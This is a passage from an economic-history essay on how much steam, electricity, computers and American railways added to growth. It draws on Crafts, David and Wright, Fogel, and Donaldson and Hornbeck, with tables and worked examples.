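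| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Steam's contribution to growth was tiny for sixty years after Watt's patent and peaked about a century after it. Even at its peak, steam added less to yearly growth than computers and telecommunications did in the United States before 1990. The last column leaves out the normal return on capital, as the social saving does. Leaving it out halves the peak but keeps it in the same period.

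The totals also depend on which machines count as steam. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), the working paper that preceded the article, left out steamships and gave 0.38 points for 1850–70 and 0.21 for 1870–1910. The railway figures, by contrast, include more than steam. Railways were an investment equal to 30 per cent of GDP by 1855, and much of the money went into track, tunnels and stations. In the railway column, the return on all of it counts as steam's contribution, as do gains from better braking and signalling.

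The figures for 1800–30 are the least certain. The money cost of steam power in Lancashire did not change in those years while other prices fell, so the data, taken literally, imply that steam became less productive. Crafts thought this unlikely. He assumed no change in Lancashire and counted only the coal that Cornish engineers saved. The assumption hardly matters, because steam engines accounted for only about 0.4 per cent of national income at the time. In the working paper he concluded that any figure between a fall of 0.6 per cent a year and a rise of 1.2 per cent would leave his main findings intact.

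According to Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, output per worker grew by 0.43 per cent a year in 1770–1800, 0.31 per cent in 1800–30 and 0.92 per cent in 1830–60. Steam supplied about 2 per cent of this growth in the first period and about 6 per cent in the second. For 1830–60, his estimates of steam's contribution average 0.27 percentage points a year, or nearly 30 per cent of the growth. Between 1800–30 and 1830–60, growth in output per worker rose by 0.61 points and steam's contribution rose by 0.25 points, about 40 per cent of that increase.

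Those are large shares for one technology. Crafts calls an account of nineteenth-century British growth based mainly on steam "surely misconceived", because steam's effect was never large enough to dominate. I agree, but steam still contributed more than a list of small improvements would suggest. Railways supplied about 70 per cent of steam's contribution in 1830–60, so the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830 fits the acceleration far better than Watt's patent does. But a railway was itself a bundle of inventions, which makes it hard to date the growth to a single technology.

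*The Sources of British Economic Growth Since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2021) finds that British productivity growth peaked twice, in the third quarters of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The first peak coincides with steam's largest contribution.

A shortage of new uses for steam cannot explain why British growth slowed in the late nineteenth century. Some economists have argued that steam was running out of new uses before electricity was ready to replace it. Growth in industrial output per worker did fall, from 1.5 per cent a year in 1831–71 to 0.8 per cent in 1871–1911. But when Crafts repeated the calculation for industry alone, the contribution of capital deepening in steam rose from 0.18 percentage points a year in 1830–70 to 0.39 in 1870–1910, as factories were still adding engines quickly.

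### Gains that the accounts miss

Growth accounting counts cheaper power and the engines themselves as steam's contribution to growth. It leaves out spillovers, which are gains that other people get from the engines without paying the owners for them. If a cotton mill uses cheap power to run a better spinning machine, or saves money by moving closer to its suppliers, growth accounting does not add the resulting gain in cotton productivity to steam's total.

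For the years before 1850, Crafts replies that these gains were probably negligible. They would most likely have appeared in the textile industry, but von Tunzelmann showed that inventors had developed all its major advances for other sources of power. Richard Arkwright's spinning machine of 1769, for example, is known as the water frame because it ran on water power. Gary Hawke found that the railways of England and Wales had little effect on where firms set up, because canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow into large industrial centres.

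Crafts's 2002 paper also allows a rough upper limit on steam's early spillovers. It adds up the contributions of the industries that modernised most between 1780 and 1860: cotton, wool, iron, canals, shipping and railways. Output per worker grew by 0.78% a year, and these industries contributed 0.46 percentage points of that. Crafts expects this figure to include nearly all of steam's contribution, including spillovers. His later estimates of steam's direct contribution average about 0.11 points a year over the same period. Spillovers could therefore have multiplied steam's contribution by up to four, but only if we also credit steam with canals, water-powered spinning and every improvement in ironmaking.

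The same total supports the case for a bundle. Output per worker grew a little under 0.5 percentage points a year faster after 1780 than between 1700 and 1780, which is almost exactly what these industries contributed. Steam alone accounts for less than a quarter of the increase.

After 1850 spillovers may have been much larger. Steam-powered factories did not need to be beside a suitable river, as water mills did, so they could be built in towns, near workers, customers and other firms. Nathan Rosenberg and Manuel Trajtenberg argued in 2001 that the Corliss engine made it worthwhile for many American manufacturers to move to towns, where they benefited from larger factories and from having other firms nearby. Their evidence, that population grew faster where firms adopted more Corliss engines, is suggestive, but firms may also have adopted more engines in towns that were already growing.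 They also looked for industries in which the engine had clearly prompted new inventions, but found no convincing examples.

Steamships may have had similar effects by making trade cheaper and so letting countries specialise in what they did best. Crafts accepts that such gains could be important but points out that they came late, so adding them would make the second half of the century look even more important compared with the years just after Watt. This is a good defence of his dates but a weaker one of his totals, since nobody has measured the later spillovers well enough to say how much they would add.

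### Did steam free the economy from land?

A bigger challenge to the totals is that land became less important in English production, a change Bouscasse and colleagues attribute mainly to the coal-fired steam engine. Coal supplied four times as much energy in 1850 as in 1800, while the energy from animals, people, firewood, wind and water rose by only about a third. They argue that an increase anywhere near this large would have required steam or some other source of energy that needed little land.

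Crafts's method would miss most of such an effect because it multiplies the growth of steam power by steam's small share of income. If steam also made the fixed supply of land less of a constraint on the rest of the economy, extra workers and machines, even those that never used steam, produced more than they otherwise would have.

When Bouscasse and colleagues held land's importance constant, their estimate of productivity growth after 1810 was about 1 percentage point a year higher. Crafts's estimates of steam's contribution average 0.17 points a year over 1810–60. If the whole difference were added to that, steam's contribution would be about seven times as large.

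The size of this effect depends heavily on how important land was to begin with. In a simple competitive economy, Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate for the years before the Industrial Revolution would mean that landowners received 54 per cent of national income. According to Crafts's 2020 paper, they received 21.8 per cent in 1770 and 8.5 per cent in 1860. Both estimates can be right if land and labour are poor substitutes for each other, because land's share of income can then be smaller than its importance to output.

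In Crafts's own growth accounts, land's weight falls from 0.2 in 1770–1800 to 0.1 in 1830–60, while capital's rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Total factor productivity grew by 0.64 per cent a year in 1830–60 using the later weights, but would have grown by 0.92 per cent using the earlier ones. The declining importance of land therefore accounted for about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, rather than a whole point. If steam caused all of that decline, its contribution in those decades would roughly double, to more than half of the growth in output per worker.

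Steam probably did not cause all of it, because people also burned coal to heat their homes, boil salt and smelt iron. Even if every steam engine in Britain in 1800 had run at full power day and night, and had burned as much coal per horsepower as Newcomen's engines did, together they would have used less than a third of the coal energy consumed in England and Wales. Landowners' share of income also began to fall well before steam was widespread. It dropped from 21.8 per cent in 1770 to 15.1 per cent in 1830, half of the total fall up to 1860.

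The other half came in the next thirty years, as railways and high-pressure engines spread, so steam's main effect still falls after 1830. Steam helped earlier by draining coal mines that would otherwise have flooded, but Newcomen's engines were already doing this half a century before Watt's patent.

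## Why did electricity and computers pay off late?

Electricity took almost as long as steam to affect growth. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to the History News Network, but productivity in American factories did not rise sharply until the 1920s. Computers were also slow to affect growth. In 1987, some forty years after the first electronic computers, the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Slow diffusion explains part of both delays. Much of the rest arose because neither technology was worth much without complementary innovations, meaning further inventions or changes in how people organised their work.

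### Each side waits for the other

The standard model of this dependence comes from a 1995 article by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, which also popularized the term "general-purpose technology." In their model, one industry makes a core technology, such as electric motors or computer chips, and decides how much to spend on improving it. Many other industries use that technology and decide how much to spend on inventions of their own that build on it. Each kind of spending raises the return to the other. A better motor gives a textile firm more reason to design machines around motors, and once many firms have such machines, motor makers can sell a better motor to more buyers.

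A small example shows why this can cause delay. Suppose output starts at 100. Better motors alone would raise it only to 105, because factories designed for steam can't do much with them. Factories designed for motors would also raise it only to 105 if the motors were still poor. Both together would raise it to 130. Each improvement costs 8, and motor makers and factory owners split any gain equally. Neither side will go first, because acting alone adds 5, of which it keeps 2.5. But if one side has already invested, the other can add 25 by following and keep 12.5, which is more than the 8 it spends. The economy can therefore get stuck at 100, even though spending 16 would raise output by 30.

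If each improvement costs 14, the problem is worse. The two together are still worth having, since they add 30 for a cost of 28. But neither side will invest, even if it is sure the other will, because it would pay 14 to gain 12.5, with the other half of the value it creates going to somebody else. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, the industries that use a technology also affect one another. Every industry that buys motors helps pay for better ones, which benefit all the others, but no industry considers this benefit when deciding how much to invest.

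A few users usually gain enough from a new technology to adopt it before it improves, as Cornwall's mines did with high-pressure steam. Their purchases pay for improvements that attract more users, so progress is slow at first and then speeds up. Helpman and Trajtenberg built a model of long-run growth from this idea in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*. In their model, whenever a new core technology arrives, people invest in the inputs it needs, and output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. Growth speeds up only once enough of these inputs exist.

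### From one shaft to a motor on each machine

The electrification of American factories is the best-known example. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to the machines. Owners built these factories on several floors around the engine and placed machines where the belts could reach them, whether or not this suited the order of the work. In *The Dynamo & the Computer*, David (1990) used the slow replacement of this system to argue that the slow payoff from computers had a precedent.

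Simply replacing the steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy, as Ding and Dafoe (2021) point out in *Engines of Power*. The next step was group drive, in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. Owners could get rid of the shafts only with unit drive, which put a separate motor on every machine.

Motors themselves spread steadily. The table gives their share of the power that drove machinery in American factories. The figures up to 1914 come from the horsepower statistics in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*, and the last two come from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

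| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power |
|---|---|
| 1899 | 4.5% |
| 1904 | 12% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1914 | about 39% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

Electric motors' share of power rose between 1899 and 1929 at a pace that would take it from 10 to 90 per cent in about 30 years, the same pace as the imaginary invention in the first section. If each new motor had raised productivity immediately, the boost to growth would have peaked around 1919 and been about as large in the decade before as in the decade after. But total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades before the 1920s, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, a surge that began when motors already supplied half the power.

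David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to the age of the factories. An owner with a serviceable building full of shafts had little reason to scrap it, so most early motors went into old plants as group drive. Electricity was also expensive. In 1909 factories still generated the current for nearly two-thirds of their motor power, so they needed their own engines. From about 1914 to 1917, the real price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially, partly because power stations became larger and better, and partly because the utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and could raise money to build networks across whole regions.

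In the 1920s firms were investing heavily in new plants, which they could design for unit drive from the start. Without overhead shafts to support, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines in the order of the work. Materials moved through it faster and with less backtracking, and a firm could alter one department without stopping the rest. These changes saved capital as well as labour. Capital per unit of output had risen in all 17 major industry groups between 1899 and 1909, but fell in 15 of them in the 1920s.

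The gains were also widespread. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 manufacturing groups between the 1910s and the 1920s. The economist Arnold Harberger compared broad growth to yeast, which makes everything rise together, and scattered growth to mushrooms, which spring up here and there for unrelated reasons. David and Wright found that growth in the 1920s was yeast-like, whereas Harberger had found mushroom-like growth in the 1970s and 1980s. The breadth of the 1920s acceleration suggests a common cause, but electricity was not the only thing that affected all of manufacturing in that decade.

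### What else changed in the 1920s

Labour became much more expensive in the United States as immigration from Europe fell. More than a million people a year had arrived in the decade before 1914, but the First World War interrupted immigration and new laws in the early 1920s largely ended it. After 1920, hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Firms became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. More young people were also finishing high school, which employers in technically advanced industries took as a sign that they could learn new routines and work reliably.

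The new production methods had separate origins too. Henry Ford's moving assembly line was working at the Highland Park plant just before the war, and Ford openly shared the details with other manufacturers. Unit drive suited such lines better than shafts did. Machines for moving materials around a factory also spread quickly, and many did not need electricity. David and Wright consider whether each of these was a separate general-purpose technology, but choose to treat them as tributaries of electrification, partly "for the sake of brevity". They attribute the whole surge to the combination of the new factory technology and the changes in the labour market.

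In related work, they estimated electricity's part by comparing industries. Productivity growth rose more in industries that adopted more unit drive, which gives each machine its own motor. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, reports that this relationship accounts for 2.4 percentage points of manufacturing's yearly productivity growth in the 1920s. That is half of the increase from 0.5 per cent in 1899–1919 to 5.3 per cent. But firms that adopted unit drive often rearranged their factories and retrained their workers at the same time. The comparison can't separate these changes from the motors, so the 2.4 points include the effects of both.

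Britain installed similar motors a little later than America and gained much less. Its manufacturing productivity grew by 0.6 per cent a year in 1873–1913 and 1.9 per cent in 1924–37. As in America, capital per unit of output fell, and it did so in every British manufacturing group, which suggests that electrification worked in a similar way. Britain built most of its national grid in 1929–33, and by the end of the decade electric power was about as widespread in British manufacturing as in American. David and Wright attribute much of the difference in gains to the workforce and how firms managed it. American firms had long experience of paying high wages and organising work accordingly, and they could hire high-school graduates, while in Britain apprenticeship was declining and nothing had replaced it. Britain had also lost export markets and kept the pound too high in the 1920s, so the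 comparison isn't a clean test.

Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared data on the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, looking for the productivity boost that many models of general-purpose technologies imply. They found no general boost; gains varied widely across countries and industries. They concluded that the spread of such a technology is a poor guide to when growth will rise.

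This result is consistent with David and Wright's account. If the gain depends on cheap power, new buildings and suitable workers, it should be large only where all of them are present. But then the American case has little predictive value. Someone who knew in 1914 that motors would soon spread through factories in all five countries could not have predicted America's surge from that alone.

### Computers before and after 1995

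By the late 1980s American firms had been buying computers for decades, but productivity growth had fallen. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that output per hour grew by only 0.83 per cent a year in 1988–96, 2.25 percentage points less than in 1950–72. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel used the growth-accounting method for a single technology to estimate information technology's contribution, counting computers, software and communications equipment. Crafts compares their estimates, and a later update by Sichel, with similar ones for electricity.

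| Technology (United States) | Period | Added to yearly growth (percentage points) | Share of growth in output per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Information technology | 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Information technology | 1991–95 | 0.79 | 55% |
| Information technology | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

Information technology's contribution to growth was already substantial when Solow made his remark, and it more than doubled after 1995. The figures for electricity imply that it added only about 0.35 points a year in 1899–1919, half as much as information technology did in 1974–90. Crafts therefore thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected more so soon. The stock of computer hardware grew by almost 29 per cent a year in 1974–90, but it earned only 1 per cent of national income, so it added just 0.29 points a year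 to growth.

These comparisons depend on what counts as the technology. Without software and communications equipment, the contribution in 1996–2000 falls from 1.86 points to 1.15. Statisticians have adjusted computer prices for quality improvements, but nobody has done the same for electric motors. Crafts estimates that this adjustment raised the figures for computers by a little under 0.2 points. With a correction of that size, information technology before 1995 looks much like electricity in 1899–1929.

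The two technologies also raised growth in different ways, which the table does not show. About 0.7 of electricity's 0.98 points in the 1920s came from spillovers, the gains in factory productivity that accompanied unit drive. The figures for information technology include no spillovers. One study of American industries found no sign that investment in computers had raised their total factor productivity between 1974 and 1991. The contribution to total growth from productivity gains outside the industries that make the equipment then rose from 0.51 points a year in 1974–95 to 1.13 in 1996–2000. Some of this increase was probably a spillover from computers, but the economy was also booming, and Crafts found no reliable estimate of how much each contributed.

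David gives several reasons why faster computers did not quickly make their users more productive. Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, mostly for things such as training and support that did not get cheaper when chips improved. In the mid-1980s personal computers also replaced machines built for one job, such as dedicated word processors. The new machines could do far more, but firms often used them as little more than terminals for an old mainframe. Even writing a business letter now involved style sheets, file servers, backups and someone to fix the equipment. Electricity had raised productivity once firms reorganised their work around it, but by 1990 they had mostly not done the same for computers.

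### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising work takes time and money, and national accounts record very little of that spending as investment. David pointed out that this lowers measured productivity while a new technology spreads. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later formalised this idea in a model they called the productivity J-curve.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. For five years it takes ten of them off production to redesign its work around computers. Output drops to 90 while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. The firm is still as productive as before, because the ten workers are producing 10 units' worth of a new way of working each year, but the statistics don't count it. When the ten return to production, output rises to 115. The redesign used 50 units' worth of labour in all, and if it must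 earn 10 units a year to cover its wear and a normal return, only 5 of the extra 15 units are a true gain in total factor productivity. Measured productivity therefore goes from 100 to 90 and then to 115, while the true path is 100, 100 and 105.

In terms of growth rates, the relationship is approximately

measured productivity growth = true productivity growth − i × growth of unrecorded investment + u × growth of unrecorded capital

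where i is unrecorded investment as a share of output, and u is the share of income that the resulting capital earns. When a technology is new, investment grows quickly and there is little capital yet to earn anything, so the accounts understate productivity growth. Later the investment levels off while the capital keeps growing, and the accounts overstate it. If both grow steadily at the same rate and the two shares are similar, the errors roughly cancel.

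This makes it harder to date growth to a technology, because the turning point in the statistics can come years after firms began to change. A technology can even appear to reduce growth while people are working hardest to adopt it. But people can also use this argument to excuse almost any disappointment, because a technology that will never raise growth looks the same at first as one in the dip of its J-curve. The argument depends on the size of the unrecorded investment, which nobody can observe directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices, reasoning that investors pay more for firms that have built up valuable ways of working. But share prices also rise when investors are too optimistic or when a firm has little competition.

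David thought such spending mattered, but he warned against treating measurement as the whole explanation. Statisticians had measured output in some industries reasonably well before computers arrived. If computers were already greatly raising productivity, the gains should have been visible in those industries. They mostly were not, which suggests that part of the delay was real.

### Dividing a joint gain

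In the example of motors and factories, output is 100 with neither improvement, 105 with either one alone and 130 with both. How much of the gain of 30 is credited to the motors depends on the order of counting. If the motors come first, they add 5 and the new factories add 25, and in the opposite order these amounts are swapped. Once both are in place, removing either one would lower output by 25. Both of these losses are correct, but they add up to 50, so they cannot both be shares of the gain of 30.

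Economists sometimes average each improvement's contribution over all possible orders, a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Each improvement then gets 15, and the shares add up to the total gain. This is a fair convention, but it doesn't establish what the motors did. The result also depends on how many improvements are listed. Suppose the new factories consist of two things, a layout and a trained workforce, neither of which has any effect without the other. Output in every case is the same as before. But there are now six possible orders instead of two, and the motors' share drops from 15 to 11.7 only because the factories are described in more detail.

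The estimates for electricity have the same weakness. In the 1920s electricity added 0.98 percentage points a year to American growth including the spillovers from unit drive, and about 0.3 points without them. Those spillovers came from motors and rearranged factories together. Crediting them all to electricity is like measuring what the motors added once the factories had been rearranged, while crediting none is closer to measuring what the motors would have added in the old layout. Better data would narrow the estimate of the joint gain but would not determine how to divide it between the motors and the new layout.

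Invention dates can't determine which innovation deserves credit for the extra gain either. Crediting the latest innovation would attribute the growth of the 1920s to factory layouts, while crediting the earliest would attribute it to the dynamo or even older work on magnetism. Researchers can instead use data to estimate how much a particular change added, given everything else in place at the time. A motor on each machine was worth a great deal to an American manufacturer who had cheap power and a suitable workforce in 1925, but it would have been worth far less to the same manufacturer in 1895.

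### Is a general-purpose technology one thing?

Economic historians disagree about whether a single name for a bundle of innovations, such as "electricity", refers to anything definite. In 1998 Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw proposed four tests for a general-purpose technology: it has much room for improvement, can be applied across a broad range of the economy, has a wide variety of uses, and strongly complements other technologies. The range and the variety of uses are separate tests. Ding and Dafoe give the example of the screw, which firms in almost every industry use, but only to fasten things.

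Many technologies pass these tests. Lipsey and colleagues' list includes waterwheels, steam, electricity, railways, lasers and the internet, as well as ways of organising work such as the factory system and mass production. David and Wright worried that the concept was "getting out of hand", because history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. They suggested that some might be parts of others.

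In the 2008 paper *Does Economic History Need GPTs?*, the economic historian Alexander Field called the concept of general-purpose technologies (GPTs) one of the most successful "memes" in the subject. In a 2011 book, Field argued that generality is a poor guide to importance. The cotton gin had a single purpose but large effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses but added little to existing pens. Field also doubted that steam, electricity and computers have enough in common to belong in one class, and accused the theorists of getting the history wrong. For instance, they treated the dynamo as the decisive invention in electricity, but Field thought the steam turbine was what made commercial power possible.

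In a 2018 review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey replied to these and other critics. They added the requirement that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes, which excludes the felt-tipped pen. They also conceded that earlier work on the history of electricity, including their own, had put too much weight on one invention and one date, the practical dynamo of 1867. They now define electricity as the whole body of knowledge about how to generate and distribute current, including alternators, transformers and transmission lines, and regard none of these as the critical invention. They treat the steam turbine as a complementary technology outside the bundle.

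Their definition now begins "a single technology, or closely related group of technologies". This answers Field's objection about the dynamo by accepting that a name like "electricity" refers to a bundle. The boundary of the bundle is partly a matter of choice. Someone who includes the turbine will credit electricity with more growth than someone who leaves it out, and the same applies to software and computers in the growth accounts.

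The critics Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas also tested the concept by counting how often later patents in different fields cited patents from the 1920s. They found that inventions in electricity were less widely useful than those in chemistry, and questioned whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues point out that hardly anybody who patents a washing machine or a computer cites a patent for electric power, although neither would work without it. One of the supposedly chemical inventions was an alloy for electrical contacts. These are good objections to the patent test, but their more general defence is weaker. They argue that evidence can prove that something is a general-purpose technology but can hardly ever prove that it isn't, just as failing to find an angel does not prove that there are none. If the label can hardly ever be disproved, it is weak evidence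 that a technology caused a particular surge in growth.

Theorists of general-purpose technologies no longer claim that each new one has a predictable effect on growth. Early models such as Helpman and Trajtenberg's produced a slowdown followed by a surge, but Bekar and colleagues say the theorists designed them to do so, partly by assuming that only one such technology is in use at a time and that everyone recognises it on arrival. In Carlaw and Lipsey's 2011 model, several overlap and nobody can foresee what they will become. Growth in their simulations eventually stopped if no new technologies of this kind arrived, but the arrival of any particular one had no consistent effect on the growth rate, because its rise often coincided with another's decline. On this view, Ristuccia and Solomou's finding is consistent with the newer theory, which does not predict a general boost.

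Researchers comparing growth before and after a general-purpose technology must choose a starting year. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, start electricity in 1894, around the time of the first hydroelectric power from Niagara Falls, and information technology in 1971, when Intel released its first microprocessor. They end the electrical era in 1930. Bekar and colleagues call that period arbitrary, because most of what people have invented since 1930 needs electricity. They think a general-purpose technology seldom has one definite date. The electronic computer clearly became one between 1950 and 1990, but they see no particular year when that happened.

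## What did railways, roads and canals add?

If economists can tie growth to dates at all, infrastructure should be the easiest case, because every railway, canal and motorway has an opening day, whereas nobody can name the year the computer became a general-purpose technology. The best evidence comes from American railways, which economists have studied for more than sixty years. Their estimates of what the country would have lost without railways in 1890 range from less than 3 per cent of national output to 27 per cent.

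### Was the railway indispensable?

In 1960 the economist Walt Rostow called the railway "historically the most powerful single initiator of take-offs", meaning sudden shifts into sustained growth. The evidence looked strong. American companies added 26,000 miles of track between 1839 and 1859, while manufacturing surged. In 1851–52 boats carried six times as much freight as railways, but by 1889 railways carried five times as much as boats.

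Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, argued that a technology can carry nearly all the traffic while adding little to the economy. Suppose a Chicago merchant makes a profit of nine cents on each bushel of wheat shipped by boat, and a railway can deliver it for two cents less. Switching raises the merchant's profit by 22 per cent, so every merchant switches. Yet the saving on all the wheat moved this way would have been only $3.3 million, about 0.03 per cent of national output in 1890.

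The value of the railway therefore depends on the alternative. Moving a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than a cent by rail. If wagons had been the only alternative, moving the Midwest's surplus corn and wheat 900 miles would have cost an extra $2.9 billion, and Fogel thought that meat and road repairs would bring the total to more than a third of national output. But the Midwest's main grain and meat markets were all on navigable rivers or lakes, and most of the eastern and southern cities that bought from them could also receive goods by water.

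In the 1964 book *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Fogel calculated the social saving from railways for farm goods in 1890, which is the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without them. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) set out the calculation in a paper named after the book. For long-distance trade, the saving was at most $73 million, or 0.6 per cent of national output, including allowances for slower journeys, lost cargo and the months when canals froze. The saving was larger for local trade, from farms to the main markets, because farmers would have needed wagons to reach the water. Fogel assumed that land more than 40 miles from a waterway would have gone out of use, losing $154 million a year in rent. Longer wagon journeys from the remaining farms added $94 million, bringing the total for long-distance and local trade to $321 million, or 2.7 per cent of national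 output. A rougher calculation for all freight gave 4.7 per cent, according to Leunig.

Fogel regarded these figures as upper limits because they mostly leave out how people would have adapted. Without railways, more farmers would have stayed in the East, and different cities would have grown. Engineers could also have built more canals. Fogel used detailed terrain maps to plan 5,000 miles of them, and estimated that these canals and better roads would have cut the loss on farm goods to 1.8 per cent.

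In a retrospective review, the economic historian Lance Davis summarises Fogel's result by writing that without railways, Americans would have taken until 31 March 1890 to reach the income per head they had on 1 January. This makes the loss sound smaller than Fogel's own figures imply. Output per head was growing by about 1.6 per cent a year by the end of the century, according to Guinnane and Wright's memoir *Paul Allen David* (2023). At that rate, three months of growth is only 0.4 per cent, and a loss of 2.7 per cent corresponds to a delay of about 21 months.

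Fogel found little support for Rostow's further argument that railways created modern industry by buying its products. Between the early 1840s and 1860, railways accounted for 17 per cent of the change in iron output, about 5 per cent of the change in lumber and less than 3 per cent of the change in manufacturing as a whole. Davis cites an estimate by Douglass North that in 1860 American stove makers added as much value as the makers of iron rails.

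### Objections to the upper limit

Paul David published the best-known critique of Fogel's estimate in 1969. Fogel had counted only the savings on transport itself. David pointed out that if larger factories can make each item more cheaply, cheap transport brings a second gain, because a factory that can sell to the whole country can grow larger. He suggested that the total benefit could be ten times the social saving. Leunig calls this a very strong claim and notes that David named no industries in which it had happened. Leunig's own example is Sears, whose 1897 mail-order catalogue offered perhaps 40,000 products. Sears could buy and store goods on that scale only because railways could deliver them quickly and reliably to customers everywhere, which canals could not have done.

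David also questioned the extra canals. Fogel (1979) acknowledges in *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* that their estimated benefits imply a return of more than 50 per cent a year on the cost of building them. Existing canals earned 1.3 per cent in 1889, though they had to compete with railways. Either Fogel overestimated what the extra canals could do, or better transport of almost any kind was extremely valuable in nineteenth-century America. In response to a related concern that the canals might have cost more to build than expected, Fogel showed that doubling construction costs would raise the loss only from 1.8 to 1.9 per cent. This does not address whether the canals would have been less useful than he thought.

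Another assumption was that boats would have charged roughly the same prices without competition from railways. The economist Thomas Holmes disputed this, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate that higher prices for water transport could have made the loss 22 per cent larger.

### Measuring access to markets

These objections suggest that Fogel's upper limit was too low, but they don't provide a better total, and neither does comparing places with and without a railway. A new line may help one county by taking business from its neighbour, and it also helps counties further along the route that already had a station. Adding up the differences between counties would therefore count some transfers as gains and miss some gains.

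Donaldson and Hornbeck deal with this by measuring each county's market access, which depends on how cheaply it can trade with every other county and how many people live there. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, use the same approximation:

market access of a county = sum over all other counties of (population × trade cost^(−θ))

The trade cost is 1 plus the cost of shipping a ton of goods divided by the average value of a ton. The number θ measures how quickly trade falls as costs rise. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that θ was about 3 and that an average ton was worth $38.70. They assume that moving a ton one mile cost 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by water and 23.1 cents by wagon, plus 50 cents each time workers loaded or unloaded a train or boat.

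Suppose a farmer sells to a city of 100,000 people. Without a railway, the goods travel 30 miles by wagon to a river and then 1,000 miles by boat, at a total cost of $12.83 a ton. With a railway, they travel five miles by wagon to a station and then 1,000 miles by train, for $8.46 a ton. This raises the city's weight in the formula by 31 per cent, from about 42,000 people to 55,000. The train costs more per mile than the boat, but the whole trip is cheaper because it needs 25 fewer miles of wagon travel.

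This measure captures indirect effects. If a new line in Ohio makes it cheaper to send goods from Iowa to New York, market access rises in Iowa even though nobody has laid track there. Donaldson and Hornbeck compared changes in market access with changes in the value of farmland between 1870 and 1890. Land cannot move, so its price should rise when its crops become cheaper to sell. They found that a 1 per cent rise in market access raised land values by about 1.1 per cent. The result was similar when they controlled for the track in each county or used only access to distant markets, which makes it less likely that companies had built railways where farms were about to prosper anyway.

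They then removed every railway from the 1890 map and recalculated market access. In the 2016 published version, farmland loses 60 per cent of its value. All American farmland brought in about $642 million a year, or 5.35 per cent of national output, so the loss is about 3.2 per cent of national output a year. The 2013 draft has slightly higher figures, 63.5 and 3.4 per cent.

Donaldson and Hornbeck's figure is close to Fogel's 2.7 per cent, but they don't treat it as an upper limit. It leaves out consumers' gains, other industries and any effect on invention. Their method could not produce a loss above 5.35 per cent, which is what the economy would lose if all farmland became worthless.

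The two studies differ more on the alternatives to railways. Fogel thought his extra canals would recover 30 per cent of the loss in local trade, but in the 2013 draft they recover only 13 per cent of the loss. The canals would have brought most farmland within 40 miles of water, but hauling a ton of grain that far by wagon cost $9.24, enough to send it nearly 1,500 miles by rail. By 1890 the average farm was only about 10 miles by wagon from a railway shipping point, and no plausible canal network could have matched that. Better country roads would have recovered about 20 per cent of the loss, more than the canals' 13 per cent. Better roads would have brought most of their benefit even with railways in place, so railways probably did little to discourage road improvements.

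### Gains when firms produce too little

Fogel's method and the farmland method both assume that the rest of the economy works efficiently. Hornbeck and Rotemberg drop this assumption. Between 1860 and 1880, manufacturers in the average American county spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of sales. If a mill with those costs doubled all its inputs, it would roughly double its sales, so another $80 of inputs would produce about another $100 of goods.

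In an efficient economy, firms would keep expanding until the last $80 of inputs produced only $80 of goods. But firms may stop earlier because they cannot borrow or would have to cut their prices to sell more. If a mill has stopped where another $80 of inputs would produce $100 of goods, and cheaper freight leads it to expand, the economy gains $20 for each extra $80 of inputs, even if the mill's machines and methods are no better than before.

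The social saving misses this gain because it holds the pattern of shipments fixed, so no farm or factory cuts production. Fogel thought that letting people adapt could only reduce the loss from doing without railways. Little is lost when a farm or factory scales back if its output is worth only what its inputs cost. But if each $80 of inputs produces $100 of goods, the economy loses $20 whenever a farm or factory uses $80 less and nobody else puts those inputs to equally good use. The total loss can then exceed the social saving.

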